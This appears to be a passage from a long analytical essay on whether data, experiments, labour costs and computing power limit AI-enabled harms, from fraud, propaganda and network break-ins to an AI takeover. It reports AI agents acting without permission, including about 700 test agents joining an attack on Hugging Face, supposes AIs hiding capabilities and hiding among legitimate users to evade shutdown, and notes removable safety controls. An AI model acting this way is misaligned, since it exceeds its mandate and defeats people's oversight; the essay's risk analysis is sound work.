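A ceiling on the pace of research wouldn't necessarily make AI safe. At an elasticity of 0.8, AI research could still make as much as 16 years' worth of progress in one year. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, grants that the physical world is slow and that exponential growth is unlikely. But it points out that slower or irregular growth could still be too fast for people to follow, and that an AI whose aims conflict with ours might hide how capable it had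 become. On that view, the process could take years and look sudden only at the end.

### How much data does it take to learn a skill?

People learn language from far less text than machines do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. A large model might realistically be trained on 10 trillion words, about 45,000 times as many. This comparison overstates the model's inefficiency a little, because the model learns dozens of languages and more facts than any person knows. Still, people can become good lawyers or engineers without trillions of words.

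*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that data would still be a limit even if computing were cheap and programs were efficient. Developers have already used much of the best text, and recording everyone's daily life would add little, because books already contain most of what people have found worth passing on. Intelligence doesn't make up for missing data, so someone with an IQ of 150 who grew up in a rainforest would know a lot about plants but nothing about quantum physics.

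Readers replied that people can learn from 220 million words, so better learning methods must be possible, and engineers may find them. The author answered that evolution may have done much of the learning in advance, since many newborn animals can function from their first day. This weakens the comparison but doesn't refute it. A developer also does the general training only once, and people can then teach the model many new tasks with a handful of examples. Copies of the model can share what each of them learns, so a thousand copies can collect a thousand days of experience in a day.

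But experience helps little without clear feedback on what worked. Sotala draws on research by the psychologist James Shanteau, who compared professions in which experts perform well, such as chess, mathematics and weather forecasting, with those in which they perform poorly, such as stockbroking, clinical psychology and intelligence analysis. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon learn whether it was right, while intelligence analysts may wait years to find out or never do.

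Machines, like people, would probably be limited by a shortage of feedback. They can practise programming millions of times because a test shows at once whether the code works, but they can't practise overthrowing a government that way. Feedback is easier to get for persuasion, since a machine that talks to a million people can see within minutes how each responds. So a shortage of feedback restrains a machine most when its plan is a single large event with no earlier trials to learn from.

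### Which harms have to wait for experiments?

Many harms, such as fraud and break-ins that use known weaknesses, need no new discovery. Premise 3 doesn't limit these harms, so only the cost of the work matters. It also gives little protection against new attacks on software, because the attacker can test them quickly.

The limit is strongest for weapons that depend on new biology or new physics. Someone who wanted to create a disease unlike any in nature would have to find out how it behaves in living things and wait for the results, as a drug company does. Manhattan Project physicists understood the principle of the atomic bomb well before they had one. Much of the remaining work was producing the uranium and plutonium in enormous factories, and better thinking could have shortened that work but not eliminated it.

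Some dangerous work requires no new discovery, because the method is already published, but it still takes practical skill and materials. A model could therefore be dangerous just by helping a novice correct mistakes that the written instructions don't cover. Cotra worries that AI could guide an untrained person through making a known virus. Narayanan agrees that the world is badly prepared for pandemics, but says it is unclear how much AI adds to that danger and questions whether a lack of advice is what stops people now. If the obstacle is materials or laboratory skills, he would rather have suppliers screen orders and check customers than have governments pause AI development.

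An AI acting on its own would need somebody to carry out its experiments. According to *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an AI that seemed helpful and promising might get around this, presumably because people would give it what it asked for. The machine that Amodei hopes will cure diseases would have robots, laboratories and human assistants. A society that adopted his plan would speed up medicine but also lose some of the protection that Kelly describes.

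Slow experiments also hold back defenders, often more than attackers. A vaccine maker has to show that its vaccine works and is safe for healthy people, while someone spreading a disease needs no approval and may not care how well the attack works. If both sides get machines that think instantly, an attacker using a known method may have almost nothing left to wait for, but defenders will still have to run their trials.

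## Which harms depend on machine labour being cheap?

An attacker who has no experiments to wait for still has to pay for the work, but the price matters much more for some harms than for others. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide the ways AGI might threaten humanity's existence into two groups. In the first, a superintelligent machine does one exceptional thing, such as designing a virus or a swarm of tiny robots that kills everyone. No employer buys work like that, so the price of ordinary machine labour doesn't affect it. In the second, machines do enormous amounts of work that people can already do, until they displace human labour or people live for pleasures that machines supply. Their $25 threshold matters only for the second group.

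The same division is useful for lesser harms. A one-off harm needs a task done once, such as a break-in at a particular bank, while a bulk harm needs a great many ordinary tasks, such as fraudulent conversations with a million people. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have in mind one-off tasks that are beyond human ability, but people can already carry out many one-off harms. A skilled criminal, for example, can break into a bank's network. They also go slightly too far in calling cost irrelevant to one-off harms, because few attackers could pay for a task that took 600 million hours, even once. But a one-off harm can be worth paying for even when the machine costs far more than a person.

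### When does an attack pay?

An attack pays when

p × V > C.

Here p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and C is the total cost, which includes labour, equipment, and the penalty for getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught. For a thief, V is the money he expects to take. For a government or a fanatic, V is the most they would give up to see the harm happen, which may be everything they have.

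Suppose a gang thinks it has a 10% chance of breaking into a large company and extorting $5 million, so the attempt is worth $500,000 on average. If it takes 1,000 hours of skilled work, it costs $150,000 at $150 an hour and $15,000 at $15 an hour. The gang goes ahead at either rate, because labour would have to cost more than $500 an hour to deter it.

Suppose a fraudster holds ten-minute conversations with strangers, and one in a thousand hands over $500, so each conversation brings in 50 cents on average. Hiring a person at $6 an hour costs $1 per conversation, so the fraudster loses money. If a machine does it for 5 cents, the average profit is 45 cents per conversation, or $450,000 for a million of them. The fraud is profitable only if labour costs less than $3 an hour.

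A break-in can belong to either group, depending on the target. Say the gang attacks small firms instead, and each attack takes 100 hours of work and has a 10% chance of success. If labour costs $150 an hour, only firms that would pay more than $150,000 are worth attacking. At $15 an hour, the threshold falls to $15,000, and far more firms would pay that much. Cheap labour therefore adds little danger for the most valuable targets, which were always worth attacking, and much more for targets that used to be too small to be worth the work.

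### Accomplices who talk

A criminal who needs human help has to find willing and trustworthy accomplices as well as pay them. Most people refuse to take part in serious harm, and everyone who refuses has learned something about the plan. If nine in ten say no, a gang that needs 20 accomplices has to approach 200 people, and 180 of them then know about the plan and have no stake in its success. Those who agree may tire, quarrel or quit, and the gang then has to find replacements it can trust.

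Human accomplices may also talk. If each has a 2% chance of giving the plan away, the chance that at least one does is 33% with 20 accomplices and 98% with 200. Suppose the plan is worth $10 million, would certainly succeed if it stayed secret, and needs 20 people at $50,000 each. Wages come to $1 million, and the risk of exposure costs another $3.3 million on average. A gang that could use machines with no risk of a leak should therefore be willing to pay up to $4.3 million for them, more than four times the wages.

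Even propaganda groups that recruit openly have this problem. In 2022, a reporter for the St Petersburg publication Fontanka got through a job interview with Cyber Front Z, a Russian group that posts propaganda on social media, and published its pay and its quota of 200 comments a shift. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) used those figures to estimate what propaganda costs.

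### Machines can refuse too

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a company that runs a model for its customers can record everything they ask. These safeguards hinder attackers, who can nevertheless often avoid them. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked several agents to find weaknesses in a university's network, with its permission. Two agents refused, but the researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, which ran on the same underlying models, never did. The refusals therefore depended on the software and instructions around the model as well as on its training.

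Musser calculated how much it would cost propagandists if a company monitored its model for misuse and closed their accounts. Each closure would take a worker between half an hour and two hours to get around. Monitoring would make little difference if it caught fewer than one post in a thousand. The savings from using the model, up to $3.5 million over ten million posts, would disappear once monitoring caught somewhere between one post in a hundred and one in ten. However, propagandists could switch to a model they downloaded and ran themselves. If that model worked 90% as well, even the best monitoring of the company's model would add less than $250,000 to their costs.

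By 2026, downloadable models were good enough to make this a serious problem for computer security as well. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivals leading American models as an agent and costs about half as much to run. Anyone who downloads it can remove its safety controls. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and another downloadable model perform about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so a closed model's refusals mostly just delay an attacker who can wait that long.

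An attacker who runs the model himself can also delete its records, though he can't delete those his victims keep. Surviving records can be very detailed. After one of its own tests went wrong, AISI went through 122 runs and listed 19 things that agents had done on the live internet without permission. The incident also suggests that an attacker's agents may do things nobody asked for and draw attention to the plan.

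### Propaganda was already cheap

Musser's 2023 estimates use old prices, but they show which parts of a propaganda campaign cost money. According to news reports, Russian operations paid workers between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour, and each worker produced between 5 and 25 posts an hour. Musser drew values at random from these ranges and got an average cost of 44 cents per post. A model could write a post for 0.06 to 0.24 cents at the prices companies charged, or for up to 2.4 cents on the propagandist's own equipment.

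Most campaigns would still have needed a person to review the model's drafts. Musser's formula for the cost of a usable post is the same as for the cost per successful task, (a + v) ÷ p, where p is now the share of drafts that are usable. Reviewing a draft costs 8.8 cents if it takes a fifth as long as writing one. The model adds another cent per draft, so a usable post costs 13 cents if three-quarters of the drafts are usable and 39 cents if a quarter are. Musser tried review speeds between two and ten times the speed of writing, and found that on average a model saves money once about 25% of its drafts are usable. At 75%, a campaign of ten million posts would save more than $3 million.

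This is a large percentage of a small total cost. Paying people to write ten million posts would cost about $4.4 million, which any government can afford. Using data Twitter published on campaigns it had removed, Musser estimated that groups linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million messages by the end of 2021. Some of these were crude automated posts, but the cost of writing evidently wasn't stopping governments. Musser adds that a network of fake accounts often costs more to maintain than the posts do to write, and a language model does little to reduce that cost.

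The saving matters more to a small group. Such a group would pay $440,000 for a million posts using human writers, about $130,000 using a model and a reviewer, and perhaps $10,000 using a model alone. Musser thought models could already work without review when the aim was only to distract people, because the quality of each post would hardly matter.

Fraudsters, unlike propagandists, can send the same email to millions of people for almost nothing, and they did this long before language models. Cheap machine labour makes little difference to that kind of fraud. It matters for fraud in which someone has to write to each victim individually or keep a conversation going for days, because the cost of labour used to limit the number of victims. Musser noted in 2023 that earlier research on AI-written phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) had not examined whether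 using AI saved criminals anything.

### The listener costs more than the speaker

The most effective persuasion also works through long conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

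The table shows, for each kind of persuader, the cost of a typical 14-minute conversation and how far opinions moved compared with the control group. The costs exclude bonuses and preparation.

| Persuader | Hourly pay | Cost of 14 minutes | Change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | £12 | £2.80 | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 | £5.60 | 7.2 |
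| Elite debaters | £30 | £7.00 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | £30 | £7.00 | 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | £32.67 | 6.9 |
| AI models | None | Under 40p (estimate) | About 13 |

The estimate for AI assumes six replies of about 300 words each. The model also has to process the instructions and earlier messages before each reply, which brings the total to roughly 12,000 tokens. That would cost 36 US cents at $30 per million tokens, or less than a cent at 50 cents per million, the median price in early 2026. The best models cost more than the median.

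In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with the control group. Professional canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for the same charity, raised them by 7 pence. At £140 an hour, a ten-minute conversation with a canvasser cost more than £23, which donations of at most £1 could never cover. Someone using a machine that costs a few pence per conversation can profit from donations this small.

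Low cost and high output are closely connected in this case. AI replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

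Suppose a campaign wanted a million conversations like these. Human persuaders would need about 233,000 hours, or 117 people working for a year, and would cost £7 million at a debater's rate of £30 an hour. AI would cost at most a few hundred thousand pounds. But the participants were volunteers paid £12 an hour, and a million of them would cost £2.8 million, far more than the AI. A real campaign usually couldn't pay people to listen, so it would have to find a million people willing to read its arguments for 15 minutes unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues see this as one of the main barriers to mass persuasion by AI, along with the checks platforms use to keep out fake accounts.

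The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. A campaign could have the machine talk to the same people every month at very little cost, but nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. People may also respond differently to someone they know, or when more than £1 is at stake.

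### What a break-in costs

Lin and colleagues compared how well machines and people found weaknesses in a real network of about 8,000 computers. Ten security professionals searched for up to ten hours, and the researchers scored their findings by difficulty and seriousness. The AI system, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, of which the researchers scored the first ten. One version used GPT-5, and the other a mixture of models.

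The paper's summary compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional and reports that ARTEMIS placed second overall, but these results come from different versions. The version that placed second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the professional, while the $18 version placed seventh.

| Tester | Place | Valid findings in ten hours | Cost of ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
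|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1st | 13 | $600 | $46 |
| ARTEMIS with mixed models | 2nd | 9 | $590 | $66 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7th | 6 | $182 | $30 |
| Average professional | | 6.9 | $600 | $87 |

These costs per finding don't account for how serious each weakness was or for the work of checking each report. Checking matters because nearly half of the cheap version's reports were wrong. If a person spent an hour at $60 checking each report, the cheap version would cost about $140 per valid finding and the average professional about $149. An attacker can skip that check and try each supposed weakness instead.

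The $60 is a salary divided by hours worked, and hiring a professional for a short job costs more. Lin and colleagues paid each participant a flat $2,000. The agents' costs are also incomplete, because they leave out the researcher who watched the agents at all times. The university's staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

In 2026, the AI Security Institute tested newer models on a longer job. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending, and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish, in three of ten attempts. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*,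 published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, quotes prices that AISI later published for attempts of this size: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models finished the attack, and Crosley found no published price for an attempt that succeeded. He notes that Mythos Preview's list price per token was five times that of Opus, which suggests about $425 per attempt. Each completed attack would then cost about $1,400 if three attempts in ten succeeded, or about $700 if six in ten did. A professional at $60 an hour would cost $1,200 for the 20 hours.

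So the machine's price was within a factor of two of a person's wage on both occasions, and either amount is trivial next to what a criminal could extort from a company. Price can't have stopped machines from carrying out such attacks before April 2026. The models AISI had tested until then couldn't finish this attack within the same 100 million tokens. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security task that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the two newest models then exceeded that trend.

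Money can buy some extra ability, but with diminishing returns. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every attempt used its full allowance, each success would take an average of 40 million tokens with the smaller limit and 167 million with the larger one. Many short attempts would then be cheaper than a few long ones, except on tasks that short attempts never solve. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An attacker may also prefer long attempts because each failure risks alerting the victim.

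Longer jobs also need more computing. Across 78 security tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task rose with the time it would take a person. An attack that would take experts months could therefore cost far more than $1,400, even if a model were able to finish it.

### Does cheap labour help the attacker or the defender?

Defenders can use the same machines. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) expects software companies to have agents search their own programs for weaknesses until the budget runs out. He argues that falling prices won't help them, because they will still need to buy more tokens than attackers do unless models reach a point where further searching finds little. Willison (2026) concludes that companies have a strong incentive to spend as much as possible on security reviews.

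Breunig's rule is too pessimistic for widely used software. A company can search a program before releasing it, and once it fixes a weakness, no attacker can exploit it, even if attackers together spend ten times as much as the company. Suppose a program has ten weaknesses, and each search has a 5% chance of finding any given one. After 100 searches, the chance that any of the ten remains unfound is about 6%. At $85 a search, this costs $8,500, or less than a cent per customer for a program with a million customers.

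The calculation is less favourable for a hospital that runs an old program nobody else uses, because it has to pay the whole $8,500 itself. It may also lack the staff to make and test the repairs, and it may have to switch off equipment that patients need. Until it makes the repairs, cheaper searching mostly helps attackers. The same is true of devices whose makers no longer issue updates. If attackers have a better model than the defender, they may also find weaknesses that the defender's model would miss however many searches it ran. After the Mythos tests, AISI advised organisations to get the basics right, such as installing updates, controlling access and keeping logs. Much of that work depends on staff and management, so it won't get cheaper as fast as tokens do.

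A defender against fraud has to check many honest messages for each fraudulent one. If checking a message costs a tenth of a cent and one message in a thousand is fraudulent, the defender spends $1 for each fraudulent message. That is more than the 50 cents such a message costs its recipients on average in the earlier example. If the price of checking falls tenfold, the defender spends only 10 cents to prevent the same loss. So the fall in price that makes the fraud profitable can also make it worthwhile to check every message, provided that the email or phone company has a reason to pay to prevent losses its customers would otherwise bear.

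Political persuasion is harder to defend against, because campaigns have a right to persuade people and nobody can fix a voter's opinions the way a company fixes a program. Machines can check facts cheaply, and Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check the claims in their conversations. But participants could hardly tell which persuaders made more false claims, so a check would help them only if they saw the results. Platforms may do better to limit what remains expensive for a campaign, such as fake accounts and access to people's attention. A $2 fake account that lasts for ten conversations adds 20 cents to the cost of each one. If the platform removes it after one conversation, it adds the full $2, several times what the AI model costs.

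## How much computing power exists, and who could use it to do harm?

A break-in or a fraud campaign takes so little work that price is the main limit. A takeover might need so many machine workers that the number of chips in the world matters too. Grace argued that the chance of a takeover depends on how much thinking the machines can do in total, which depends on how many chips there are and who controls them.

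### Karnofsky's 300 million copies

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that machines no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He started from the observation that training a model takes far more computation than running it. He assumed 10^30 FLOP to train the first human-level machine and 10^14 FLOP/s to run one copy. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

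10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 317 million years of work. With as much computation as the training took, the developer could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money and rent more computers. If the training took only 100 days, the same computers could run more than a billion copies at once.

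Karnofsky took both numbers from the range in a report by Ajeya Cotra, but he assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Carlsmith's figure for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, would cut the 300 million copies to about 30 million. The training figure is also far beyond what present models have used. *Counting AGIs*, an essay that compares such estimates, extends Epoch AI's projection of the largest training run the world could support. The extended projection passes 10^30 FLOP in 2034. A developer who succeeded with 10^28 FLOP could run a hundredth as many copies, if each copy needed the same computing power.

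Training a language model like GPT-3 on one token takes about three times as much computation as generating one token afterwards. The computation that trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens could therefore generate about 900 billion. Spread over 100 days, that is 104,000 tokens a second. *Counting AGIs* equates this to 7,800 workers if a person's work equals 13 tokens a second, or 90,000 if it equals about one, which is typing speed. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the range would be 260,000 to 3 million. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, similarly estimated that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4.

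To get Karnofsky's 300 million at 13 tokens a second, a developer would have to train such a model on thousands of times more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and nobody has that much. His number is plausible only if training comes to need far more computing power for some other reason, such as long practice at difficult tasks, while running the model still needs little.

The first machines to match the best human experts may do it by thinking at great length. *Counting AGIs* considers models that need up to 10,000 times as many tokens as a person for the same work. If they needed 1,000 times as many, Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million workers would fall to 300,000. Machines this capable might then be scarce for a while, even if weaker ones were plentiful.

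Some readers asked how a developer that had spent its whole budget on training would pay to run the copies. Karnofsky answered that if investors had funded the project while it was speculative, at least that much more money would probably be available once it worked. Recent spending supports him, since OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

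### Machine workers on existing chips

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* makes a similar estimate for the chips OpenAI had in 2025. OpenAI was using computing power equal to that of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips to run its models. Epoch AI used that figure and the number of messages users sent to estimate that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day.

It then worked out how many tokens equal a day of human work, in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's output equal to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on METR tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens equal 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the methods gave about 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by 10^15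 FLOP/s for a brain gives only about 100,000. (Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is 70 times 100,000.)

The 7 million "worker equivalents" can do only the tasks that GPT-5 can do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees with them. A commenter on *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* concluded that counting worker equivalents probably misleads more than it helps if people read only the headline number.

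Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download. These chips make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. With the long inputs typical of agents, the paper estimates that they could produce between 500 million and 6 billion tokens a second. Kimi K2.6 scores about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of model capability. If it also needs as many tokens as GPT-5 per hour of work, these chips could do the work of between 5 million and 650 million people, provided they did nothing else.

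| Estimate | Chips | Machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Milkweed, in *Compute as People* | Nvidia chips installed by the end of 2024 | 8 million at any moment |
| Epoch AI | Those OpenAI used to run models in 2025 | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Calculation from Epoch AI's figures | Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 | 5 million to 650 million |
| AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* | 6% of a leading company's computing at the end of 2027 | 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed |
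| Karnofsky | Those that trained the first human-level model | About 300 million for a year |

The ranges are too wide for a precise forecast, but even the lowest figure, at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI, is 400,000 workers. That many machine workers could do a great deal of bulk harm if someone used them all for that purpose. For comparison, roughly a billion people worldwide work mainly with information.

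### A one-gigawatt data centre

If a data centre's computing equipment draws one gigawatt and each machine worker needs one kilowatt, the site can run a million workers at once. The one-kilowatt figure is an assumption, though a reasonable guess from measurements of agents in 2026. According to Epoch AI, large sites use 60–80% of their capacity on average. At 70%, the million workers do 6.1 billion hours of work a year, as much as about 3 million full-time employees. A site of this size costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $1.40 per hour of work.

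If each worker needed twice as much power, the same supply would run half as many. The assumption of one kilowatt per worker can be checked against the number of chips. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, equal to about 1.74 million H100s. This is about 920,000 H100s per gigawatt, or roughly one per worker.

| Assumption | Workers at once |
|---|---|
| 10 kilowatts per worker | 100,000 |
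| 2.5 kilowatts, from *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* | 400,000 |
| 1 kilowatt per worker | 1 million |
| Half an H100 per worker, from Milkweed | 1.8 million |
| Epoch AI's ratio of workers to OpenAI's chips | 13 million |

The 2.5-kilowatt figure comes from an estimate that a billion machine workers would use about 5,000 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 5,000 kilowatt-hours for each worker's 2,000 hours of work. The estimate infers electricity use from token prices, so it could be badly wrong if those prices don't reflect costs. Still, most of these methods suggest that a single very large site could do as much work as a big city's entire workforce, though only on tasks the models can do.

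### How fast can the supply grow?

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that perhaps 16 million of these were running. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half. The rest served smaller developers, customers who rent chips, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on social media.

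The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, draws close to a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing power has doubled faster, every seven months, because chips have also become more efficient. Developers can build a gigawatt site in two years or less.

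The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of 29.6 gigawatts in early 2026, according to a Stanford estimate in AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate*. In 2025, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres of every kind would use about 945 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 billion in 2024. That increase would be enough to run about 60 million one-kilowatt agents around the clock.

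Electricity supply would limit a much faster expansion, even though electricity is a small part of the cost. World generation has never grown by more than about 1,500 billion kilowatt-hours in a year. Even if all of that growth went to AI every year, it would take more than three years to reach the 5,000 billion kilowatt-hours a year that a billion machine workers might use. Sites also have to wait for permits and a grid connection.

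Memory is another limit, particularly for agents. To produce each new token, a chip has to read from memory both the model's parameters and the stored record of the conversation, which is long for agents. According to Epoch AI, the same Blackwell chips that could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests could produce only 500 million when each request contained 128,000 tokens. Faster memory would therefore speed up long agent jobs more than faster arithmetic would.

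The capacity to run models grows about 3.4-fold a year as chips improve and become more numerous. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, and chip rents rose by about 30% in early 2026. Higher rents push out customers who get little value from each hour of chip use, including fraudsters who make a few cents per conversation, but they hardly matter to a gang that expects $500,000 from a break-in.

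Cost will eventually slow the growth too. Spending on chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, this spending would have to more than double each year for their computing power to quadruple annually. The world couldn't afford that for long unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

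### Who pays for the chips?

One kilowatt of data-centre capacity costs about $8,500 a year. The table shows how many one-kilowatt workers different budgets would support at that price. The budgets for the state and the gang are examples.

| Who uses the machines | Spending per year | Workers running all year |
|---|---|---|
| State | $10 billion | 1.2 million |
| OpenAI, on its planned spending for 2026 | $50 billion | 5.9 million |
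| Criminal gang | $1 million | 120 |
| System secretly using 0.1% of OpenAI's computing | $50 million, paid by OpenAI | 5,900 |

A large state has the money but may be unable to get the chips. In Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China 15%. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. But a state can take over computers on its own territory, and a government that believed its survival was at stake would not compare the cost with wages.

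Companies control far more computing power than any criminal does. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A company that used its chips to do harm would lose the money customers would otherwise pay to use them, and would risk lawsuits and prosecution. The lost income and legal risks restrain a business that wants to keep trading, but they wouldn't restrain a leader who hoped to use the chips to seize power and escape the courts.

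The gang's 120 workers would be enough for many of the break-ins and frauds in the previous section, but not for anything like a takeover. The gang would probably have fewer than 120, because it would have to pay market prices to rent chips, though it could also steal access to someone else's.

A machine acting without permission can use computing that someone else pays for. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents when about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI and METR published reports on the incident in August. OpenAI paid for the computing used in the attack, though nobody there had decided that the attack was worth its cost.

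At one kilowatt each, 1,200 agents would cost about $28,000 a day to run. OpenAI's planned spending on computing in 2026 is $137 million a day, nearly 5,000 times as much, so the company probably wouldn't notice the agents from its bills. OpenAI identified the agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. An attack pays when p × V > C, but the cost C is close to zero for a system that spends its owner's money. Cost restrains such a system only if the owner enforces a limit on each agent's spending.

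### Switching off the large sites

High costs also make computing easier to control, because they concentrate it in large data centres that are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds these sites using satellite images, building permits and news reports. Its database covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites. Since five companies own most of the chips, a government that wanted to stop a dangerous system would have relatively few owners to contact. It could also require them to check who rents their chips, and order them to disconnect a site in an emergency.

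This would be a strong safeguard against a takeover that needed millions of machine workers. A million workers that each draw one kilowatt would need a gigawatt, about 3% of the AI data-centre capacity in the Stanford estimate. Anyone who built a new site for them would leave evidence that satellites can see.

Karnofsky expected machines to hide among legitimate users. They might recruit people to rent computers for them, or appear to be doing a company's work while pursuing their own plans on its servers. Satellite images can't reveal what a data centre is computing. A group of 10,000 workers drawing one kilowatt each would use 10 megawatts, 1% of a gigawatt site's power, and could easily pass for an ordinary customer.

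Even when the owner finds the right site, switching it off may deprive some users of a service their work depends on, and OpenAI serves around a billion people. An owner who isn't sure anything is wrong may therefore wait. The difficult decisions would come before a takeover was obvious. Once it was obvious, people would have a strong shared interest in fighting it, as a commenter on Karnofsky's argument pointed out.

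Outsiders also know much less about computing sites in some countries than in others. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database are Chinese, because researchers can't verify more from open sources. Controlling the supply of computing power would work much better if governments could inspect one another's sites. Otherwise, each would worry that a rival was keeping its own machines running.

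### Models that anyone can download

A developer can't switch off copies of a model after people have downloaded it. In 2026, the best downloadable models were only months behind the best closed ones. Kimi K2.6's score in May was close to GPT-5's from the previous August, a gap of about nine months. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap on security tasks at four to seven months.

Running such a model takes far less equipment than training it. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at the precision Epoch AI assumes. A Blackwell GB200 chip has about 186 gigabytes of memory, so four of them can hold the model with about 240 gigabytes left over, enough to store the context of about 50 agents at 128,000 tokens each. The four chips would draw roughly 11 kilowatts, about as much as four or five electric kettles. A small company could own such a machine, and satellite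 images would not reveal it.

Better software also reduces the equipment needed for a given level of ability. A government that restricted large computing sites today might therefore delay an attacker by months, and would have to restrict smaller and smaller computers to keep the same protection.

Control is more practical during training, as long as the best models require large sites that few organisations can afford. A government could require developers to test models before publishing them, or forbid publication of the most dangerous ones. The rules would have to cover foreign developers, because an attacker needs only one capable model that has been released.

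Computing power and energy still limit very large operations, even when attackers can download the models. A million agents like the 50 above would need about 80,000 chips and 220 megawatts of power. A site of that size would be visible, and its owner would have to obtain the chips and a connection to the grid. An attacker might avoid needing such a site by spreading the agents over thousands of hijacked computers, but each computer would need enough memory for the model, and its owner might notice the intrusion.

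## If people were cheaper, would machines still need them?

The shortage of chips that limits attackers might also keep people in work. If there are never enough machines to do everything, people have to do the rest, and some economists think they could earn good wages for it. Others go further and hope machines that profit from human work would have a reason not to harm people.

### Why the better worker still hires

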